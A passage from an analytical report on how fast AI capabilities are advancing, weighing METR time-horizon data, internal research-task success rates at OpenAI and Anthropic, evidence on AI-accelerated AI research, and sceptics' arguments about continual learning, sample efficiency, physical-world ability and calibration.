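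Time horizons have the same problem, even though two hours is exactly twice one hour, because the hours measure the length of a task rather than a model's ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each of METR's tasks was for AI from which models solved it. Difficulty generally rose with length, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. For a model, getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

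METR defends its exponential curve by showing that a straight line and a hyperbola fit the data up to March 2025 much worse. That is a good reason to expect horizons to keep growing exponentially, but it doesn't answer Lewis, who is right that nobody can infer from the graph that AI becomes twice as capable every 3.6 months. People can still use the graph to estimate when models will finish month-long tasks, because that estimate is about tasks and doesn't require a unit of ability.

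### Reliability above 50%

Most employers would not keep someone who failed half their assignments. Marcus objects that the graph's threshold is only 50% success, although reliability has been the main problem with generative AI, and that nobody knows how the curves would look at 95% or 99%.

METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. Because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, it expects the 99% horizon to do the same. Even if it does, the 99% horizon starts from a much lower level. The table shows roughly how much lower for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours. The middle column assumes, as in the Mythos example, that the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The right-hand column follows *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI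 agents?* (2025) in assuming that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task.

| Success rate | Odds halve with each doubling | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6.8 hours | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 1.4 hours | 2 hours |
| 99% | 16 minutes | 23 minutes |

These figures are illustrations, not measurements, and the 99% row lies far outside the range METR can test. Still, they help explain how a model can complete a three-day task and also fail a 20-minute one. If the 99% horizon were 16 minutes, it would reach a full working day after about 18 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, or nearly three years if it doubled every seven months.

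How much this matters depends on how easy it is to check the work. A programmer can run an agent's code against a set of tests and throw it away if it fails, so a 50% success rate already saves a lot of work. The same rate would be unacceptable for setting drug doses in a hospital, where a mistake can harm a patient. In many jobs between these extremes, a person has to read everything carefully to find the mistakes, so using an agent may save little time.

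### Developers working with AI

METR tested AI on real work in early 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Sixteen programmers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

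This result is dated, since the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. It is still a useful warning about surveys, because these experienced people badly misjudged the effect of AI on their own work.

METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR did not trust the numbers because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. AI probably saves the most time on those tasks, so the real saving was probably larger. The programmers' reluctance suggests that they had come to value the tools, but given the results of the first trial, it doesn't prove that the tools made them faster.

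### Unaided success on OpenAI's research tasks

These trials measured how much AI helped a person, whereas a time horizon concerns what a model can do alone. Better evidence on that comes from inside AI companies, where researchers now hand whole tasks to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents completed such tasks on their own:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
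|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate at least doubled in seven months for both task lengths, but the rates are still far lower than METR's tests would imply. A model with a 27-hour horizon should complete about 90% of three-hour tasks if its odds of success follow the pattern in the Mythos example.

For a more exact comparison, METR's curve can be applied to the October results. It gives a 50% success rate for tasks of about 2.2 hours and an 80% rate for tasks of about 16 minutes. The success rate in October was 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, or odds of 0.85 and 0.54. Measured in doublings, the midpoints of those ranges are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, so each doubling in length multiplied the odds by about 0.63. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, and raising the odds from 0.85 to 4 requires halving the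 2.8-hour length about 3.4 times.

Naam also gets 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, and about 9 minutes from similar data from Google. The agreement on 16 minutes is partly luck, because Naam raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and for faults in the agents' tools, while the calculation above uses the published rates.

The 16-minute estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it comes from extending a curve through two points to tasks about a tenth as long. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the estimate would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be less than 10. The 50% figure is much less sensitive, and would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in either case.

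Naam calculates that time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's horizons on real work at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. He concludes that the famous graphs are badly misleading about real work. But part of the difference comes from how people count hours. METR times capable people who are new to the project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, one of their hours could correspond to as many as ten of METR's, which would leave a gap of about three- or fourfold.

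OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one and 25% that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low result for coding is surprising, given how well models do on coding tests. A likely reason is that code for a large existing system has to fit thousands of other people's earlier decisions, which a self-contained test leaves out.

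These differences make the improvement since March harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents did only two kinds of work, succeeding at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involve writing code for running models. If monitoring grew from a tenth of the tasks to half, overall success would rise from 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

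Success rates could also understate progress, because researchers who come to trust agents may hand over harder problems that they used to keep for themselves. The mix of tasks has probably changed a great deal, since by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. To separate changes in the tasks from changes in the agents, OpenAI could give new agents a fixed sample of its March tasks.

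An agent that fails to complete a task alone can still save time. In earlier figures published in September, OpenAI said that four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in more than half the time, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If someone spends five minutes correcting an agent that then does six hours of work, the agent has still saved most of a day. But TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to fix.

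### Freelance projects and office work

OpenAI's data come from one company and one unusual profession. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. Agents attempt 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animations, architectural drawings, small games and data analysis. Human reviewers judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's. The median project took the professional about 11.5 hours.

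In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This increase is probably the best evidence that recent gains extend beyond code and mathematics, because many of the projects have no answer that a program could check.

The score is also higher than expected from OpenAI's figures. The October curve gives a success rate of only about 25% for tasks of 11.5 hours. The comparison is rough because the models and the standards of success differ, but one plausible explanation is that a freelancer usually gets a written brief and the necessary files, much like one of METR's testers. An employee has to know why the team abandoned an approach last year, or whom to ask when a file is missing. If so, the gap between the tests and office work may come more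 from missing context than from the length of the job.

A small study at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fits this explanation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that rank highest on its general index of AI capabilities. That standard is stricter than succeeding at one project, because an employer needs acceptable work nearly every time.

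### Whether the gap is closing

Agents do more real work than they did a year ago, but their results on tests have improved too. One way to measure the gap is by how much later models reach a given level on real tasks than on METR's tests. In OpenAI's March figures, the 50% point was about 51 minutes, close to METR's result for the best models a year earlier. In the October figures, it was 2.2 hours, close to the horizon of GPT-5 from August 2025. Performance on OpenAI's real tasks was therefore about 12 months behind METR's tests in March and about 14 months behind in October.

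This comparison treats an hour at OpenAI and an hour on METR's tests as equal. If an OpenAI researcher's hour is equivalent to several hours on METR's tests, the lag is shorter. Either way, these figures show no sign that the lag is shrinking. Between March and October, the 50% point on OpenAI's tasks doubled about every five months, while METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, so the ratio between the two is growing.

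The 80% point gives more support to the sceptics. By the same calculation, it rose from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, a gain of less than a third in seven months. Naam, using more of OpenAI's data, also finds that the 80% point grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolated. If that continued, agents would attempt ever longer jobs while remaining unreliable at short ones, and people would still have to check most of their work. But small errors distort the 80% figures most, and a change in the kinds of task that researchers delegate could produce the same pattern.

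A steady lag of about a year between tests and real work would only slightly weaken the claim that AGI is near. If tests keep improving at the recent pace, AI would reach 50% success on real month-long software tasks in late 2028 instead of autumn 2027. The claim would be much weaker if progress on some kinds of work were not following the tests at all. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the speed-up since 2024 mainly in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The jump on the Remote Labor Index suggests that it now has for many of these tasks. METR's failed evaluation designs suggest that choosing what is worth doing, which takes up much of a senior professional's time, may still be an exception.

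## AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike most office work, successful AI research produces better AI. If AI does part of this research, and the improved AI can then do more of it, progress could keep getting faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for an AI that designs its successor without human help, but here it means any case where AI speeds up the research that produces more capable AI. The statistician I. J. Good described an extreme version in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". According to Fortune (2026), many AI safety experts fear such an explosion because AI could rapidly advance beyond people's ability to control it.

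This loop is one of the main reasons many people expect AGI within a few years. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. The argument has five premises:

1. AI already does a useful share of AI research.
2. As AI improves, it will do more of this research.
3. Research effort will grow faster than new improvements get harder to find.
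4. Nothing else that the research needs, such as computing power or human judgement, will run short.
5. The resulting improvements will be in general ability, not only in coding and other work that is easy to check.

If all five are true, AGI could be near even if today's systems are a long way from it.

Few people dispute that AI already does useful research work. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks they are given, and Infobae reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026. Claude "led" a task if it could do most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without supervision. OpenAI considers its agents equal to a research intern and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

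### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

A simple calculation shows why AI's help alone doesn't guarantee acceleration. Divide progress into equal steps, each of which improves AI by the same amount. After each step, research effort grows by a factor g, because better AI does more of the work. The effort needed for the next step also grows, by a factor d, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Then

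length of step n = length of the first step × (d / g)^(n − 1)

Suppose the first step takes 12 months and research effort grows by 50% after every step.

| Growth in difficulty per step | Length of the first five steps, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12, 9.6, 7.7, 6.1, 4.9 | 40 |
| 50% | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 |
| 80% | 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7, 24.9 | 89 |

AI helps equally in every row, but progress accelerates only if difficulty grows more slowly than effort. With 20% growth in difficulty, the steps get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into five years. That is impossible, so something would eventually have to slow the process. The important question is how capable AI would be by then.

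Effort also requires more than researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of both people and AI, and compute is the computing power used to run experiments. The exponents are a modelling choice, but they reflect the sensible assumption that research needs labour to come up with ideas and compute to find out which ones work.

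If labour grows by 50% per step but compute stays the same, effective effort grows by only 25% under the formula. If difficulty grows by 20%, the five steps would take 55 months instead of 40. If it grows by 30%, progress would slow. Whether the loop accelerates may therefore depend on how many chips a company can get.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the assessment at length.

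Much of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. After October 2025, the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result depends partly on models Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting acceleration.

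METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their research and rarely contributed on its own. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

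Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. That judgement deserves some weight, partly because METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration and moved away from that view after seeing the data, though they still disagreed about how to interpret it.

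Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had a much larger effect on their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey in May, its objections included the sample size and Anthropic's framing. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, also asked exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

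A twelvefold gain is also hard to reconcile with how jobs work. In a discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader notes that if a job is half coding and half other necessary work, making the coding instantaneous would only double the job's speed. For someone to become 12 times as productive, the tasks that AI doesn't speed up must have taken no more than a twelfth of their time before. If labour had become 12 times as productive, Greenblatt's formula would give a pace 3.9 times as fast with fixed compute, which is outside the range METR considers likely. Doubling the pace would require labour to be about 3.5 times as productive.

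### Spending, catching up and a low starting point

A company can improve faster for reasons other than AI speeding up its research. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its rivals, which is easier than advancing the frontier. METR warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. If it was 30% below the company's normal pace, the real speed-up would be 1.3-fold instead of 1.9-fold.

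OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the best models OpenAI tracks have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the Epoch index since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher. But Epoch AI's period begins after the first reasoning models appeared, and progress may already have sped up by then.

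The arrival of reasoning models is another possible cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI analysed three measures of AI capability and found that two separate trends fitted the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. This could explain much of the general acceleration since 2024 even if AI were not speeding up AI research. It explains less of METR's result, because METR's earlier comparison period already included more than a year of reasoning models.

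Increased spending may be the most important rival explanation. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of Anthropic's acceleration, though their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about threefold a year.

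METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce models, did not cause the acceleration. But companies also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to buy them more of it. Once Tadepalli counts this extra compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. For comparison, if labour and experimental compute had both doubled, the pace would have doubled too, with labour contributing a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. AI would then account for only slightly more than half of the gain, even if it had supplied all the extra labour.

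For predicting AI progress, whether a company can keep buying compute matters more than whether AI deserves credit for making past purchases worthwhile. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a second loop, in which better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more compute. Leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. This loop is real, but it needs ever larger sums. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, and two more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $640 billion.

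### Algorithms and chips

If AI progress came mainly from training on more chips, automated researchers could not speed it up much, because chip production would limit it. They could do far more if progress came mainly from better algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

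*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a sixth of the computation. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If one developer's training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, the two improvements together would be equivalent to a 15-fold increase in compute each year. Algorithms would account for about two-thirds of that increase on a logarithmic scale.

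These figures support the view that research matters more than the size of training runs. Chips still matter, though, because researchers have to test new algorithms on them. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and OpenAI expects it to become a more important constraint as agents remove other bottlenecks. OpenAI's researchers were each running a record number of experiments in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than before.

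### The fall in pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, offers another kind of evidence, a record of the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On the company's own code, Pachocki reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. In the usual units, this means GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. A later model with a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of about 47%, began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

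Most of the recent fall in pretraining loss came suddenly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of the training run, would suggest a slowdown.

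The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the factor of seven too large. But it would not explain why later models that use the same tokens have improved so quickly.

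The fall is therefore good evidence that progress has sped up, but OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. He does report that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Pachocki thinks AI could bring an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it has in mathematics. He admits that pretraining research relies more on experiments, but notes that researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. The comparison is only partly convincing, because checking a proof takes little compute, while a new training method has to be tried, and one that works on a small model may fail on a large one. If agents propose 1,000 plausible methods, a company with enough chips to test 50 still has to choose among them.

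### Who has the ideas

OpenAI asked its researchers who had come up with the key ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the pretraining researchers credited people with every idea they considered central. Models had only helped carry out those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. Infobae reports that one credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

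For both models, researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited every idea they named to people. They may have underestimated AI's part, since it is easy to forget who suggested what in a long conversation. But their answers are consistent with OpenAI's usage data from September, in which high-level planning made up a very small share of what agents wrote.

Some researchers said that agents lack "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. According to TechRadar, agents also struggle with planning experiments and producing reliable results. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long. The change between the two Astra models gives this doubt some support, but it concerns a handful of ideas in one area.

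In a separate survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in another question, 30% of its compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, losing that many staff would slow progress by about 24%, and losing that much compute by about 15%. If these answers reflect the agents' real value, the agents speed up research by 17% to 32%. Answers to hypothetical questions are poor evidence, but these imply a speedup well short of a doubling and much smaller than the Slack polls at Anthropic implied.

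### From checkable tasks to general ability

Even if AI has doubled the pace of research, it may not have doubled the pace of progress towards AGI. Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR is less certain that the acceleration extends to broader and less well-specified work. However, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's assessment, reports that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

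Suppose AGI would have been ten years away at the old pace. If everything AGI requires now improves twice as fast, it is five years away. With a speedup of 1.3 to 3 times, which is METR's range, it would be 7.7 to 3.3 years away. But if one necessary ability still improves at the old rate, AGI is still ten years away.

Pachocki expects wider gains because of how earlier abilities emerged. As loss fell, GPT-3 became able to learn from examples in its prompt and GPT-4 became able to reason in steps, though nobody had designed them to. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. They might include the abilities AI still needs to become AGI, or they might be more abilities like those in mathematics and cybersecurity. Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability, since models improved enormously between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while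 their loss hardly changed.

However, a system that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else could start the loop, and it might discover how to build a more general system. This possibility is the best reason to take faster progress on narrow tasks seriously. The system would have to become good at choosing research directions, and researchers would need a way to tell whether a new method had worked. They can measure a model's loss as soon as a training run ends. But if the missing ability were learning a job over six months, a convincing test might also take six months, and faster coding would not shorten it.

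## Abilities that sceptics say are missing

Sceptics doubt that AI can gain lasting skills and knowledge from experience after its main training has ended. Learning a job over six months requires this ability, which is called continual learning. Sceptics also doubt that AI can learn from few examples, understand the physical world, recognise when it does not know something, or judge which questions are worth asking.

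### Continual learning

The Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) made a well-known version of the argument that LLMs don't learn on the job. A new employee can remember a correction next month, but an LLM starts each session without it. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, had probably spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his own production work. He concluded that large companies were slow to use LLMs because it is hard to get normal, humanlike work out of them, not because managers are stodgy. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seems. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, says in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* that models have no very good way to update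 their beliefs after a failure. He would not call a model AGI until it could get itself unstuck.

A trained model can use whatever is in its input, and a harness can save notes for later, but the model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Developers could keep training it on new experience, but this can overwrite old skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the discovery of this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, to 1989.

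A toy network with two weights shows how it happens:

output = w₁ × a + w₂ × b

Suppose the network has learned to answer 2 when a and b are both 1, using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It now has to learn to answer 3 when a is 1 and b is 0. Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on that answer. The new answer is correct, but the old one is now 4. Training on both examples together would find weights of 3 and −1, which get both right. Developers do something similar, called replay, when they mix old material into new training. Replay works, but it takes extra computation and would be expensive to do separately for millions of users.

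Notes and long inputs are the usual substitute. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much they help. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database in which prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for other products. An agent that remembers such quirks needs fewer queries later on. Halfway through, the database changes and some of the agent's knowledge becomes wrong. The measure of learning is

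gain = (score with experience − score without it) / (maximum score − score without it)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from a fresh start and 55 with experience has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in the input, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. Stored memories sometimes did harm because they contained hasty generalisations or outdated facts. However, these models are from the spring of 2026, and a person might also fall well short of the maximum.

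The *Continual Learning Exam*, from October, covers 120 office jobs with five assignments each. To pass an assignment, an agent must satisfy every item on a checklist, about 27 on average. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of all the assignments and finished all five in 23.3% of the jobs. These figures understate how well it did on the work it attempted, because an agent that fails one assignment never sees the later ones and gets no credit for them. The agent finished 28 jobs and failed once in each of the other 92, so it passed 286 of the 378 assignments it reached, or 76%. The results show that agents can do a lot of connected work, but not how much they learned from doing it.

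AI companies may not need to change the weights if they can fit six months of work into a model's input. Patel describes this reply in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* but doubts that an ever-growing input is practical. He argues that people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. He may be right, but an employer would care only whether the work kept improving. So far, long inputs produce some improvement, but well short of the maximum possible on the benchmark.

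### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how little experience a system needs to learn something. Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and Patel puts their sample efficiency during training at about a millionth of a person's. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has long argued that people handle new situations by forming abstract concepts and analogies, and that AI lacks these or uses them unreliably.

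Patel thinks this matters because models can only practise heavily where developers can replay the same situation thousands of times. A thousand agents can each try to repair an identical copy of a program, but they can't all practise buying things on Amazon, even though it is easy to check whether an order went through. No one can rerun a court case or an election either, yet a person can become good at such work after a few cases.

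Optimists answer that a company pays for inefficient training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so what matters is how quickly the finished model learns within a session. That has improved a great deal. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles whose rules a system must work out from a few examples, rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The winner used open-source AI without internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). In the game-like ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra with its reasoning preserved needed about half as many moves per level as the median person.

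Models can therefore learn small, self-contained systems of rules from very little experience. This weakens the claim that they can't learn from few examples at all, but it doesn't show that they could learn to run a law practice from ten cases, because the rules involved are numerous and can change.

### Acting in the physical world

A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen next, including the results of one's own actions. LeCun considers world models essential and doubts that a system can get one from text. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* (2026) describes a design by LeCun, Emmanuel Dupoux and Jitendra Malik in which one part learns by observing, another learns by acting, and a controller decides when to use each. Toddlers constantly switch between watching and trying, but in current AI, engineers have to combine the two by hand. LeCun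 has also worked on a world model that adapts while planning, for instance when an object weighs less than expected, according to NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026).

In the autumn of 2026, general LLMs unexpectedly overtook specialised robot models in several simulations. Nvidia let GPT-6 Astra control a virtual robot without further training on robot data. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 74.8% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the best specialised model on the leaderboard. In another simulation, with a two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% and its predecessor 27.6%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

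Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that also involves learning. Each model practised ten tasks five times each with a simulated humanoid, keeping only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes per task. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 61 of its 100 attempts, including all ten at playing a toy piano. But none of the nine models got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. Grasping was the main problem, and every model that put a box on a shelf did so by pressing it between the robot's palms.

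LLMs are also slow. In the cheaper of two modes that Nvidia tested, Astra took about 18.6 seconds to choose each action, while a glass that falls off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds. That mode cost $1.96 per success, compared with $36.40 for the 74.8% result. Specialised models respond within milliseconds, but the two that Nvidia ran itself succeeded only 28% and 37% of the time. Some of the delay is easy to remove. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software cut Astra's median time for standing up three bottles from 16.6 to 4 minutes.

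Robots already do well at some fixed jobs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind model sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Robots that can do arbitrary physical work are much further off, and ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the main robot-learning conference in November, found that roboticists still disagree about how to build them. The simulations are strong evidence that LLMs can learn something useful about the physical world, but robots still find dishes and laundry hard.

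### Knowing when one does not know

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters most when nobody checks the work, because an overconfident agent builds on its mistakes when it could have asked for help or run a test.

Ordinary scoring encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong or blank answer earns none, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is better than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer loses four points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Developers can use such penalties in training, but only for questions whose answers they can check.

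Asawa and colleagues found that agents often stuck with early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. In a task based on medical studies, every system learned almost nothing, apparently because of misleading correlations. Later models probably do better. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at Wharton, says in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (One Useful Thing) that the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (invented facts). That is one experienced user's impression, and fewer errors don't necessarily mean better calibration, since a model that is right 95% of the time but always certain gives users no way to tell which 5% of its answers to check.

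### Choosing which questions to ask

Every famous theorem that AI proved in 2026 answered a question that a person had asked. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) gives two more examples. Researchers using Gemini 4 Carbon proved the three-dimensional case of a conjecture from 1957, which says that eight smaller copies of any convex solid are enough to cover it. Claude proved a conjecture from 1979 about the complexity of algebraic calculations. Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, says that AI has not yet shown it can formulate scientific problems on its own.

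*Continual Learning Exam* puts self-directed investigation at the top of a five-tier scale. In the fourth tier, an agent designs its own investigation of a problem it has been given, and in the fifth, it also chooses the problems. The paper places current agents in the first tier, with signs of the second. That seems too low for mathematics, where models have found their own routes to proofs, but the scale also requires agents to decide what to learn and apply it in unfamiliar fields. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR also suggests that they are weak at directing their own investigations.

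Mollick tried a more practical version, asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives which parks and water projects cities are about to fund. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the service's first issues. The choice looks sensible, but it will take about a year to find out whether it was good. That delay also makes it hard to train models to make this kind of judgement. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation as a subject for its next tests.

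### More training, symbolic tools or a new design

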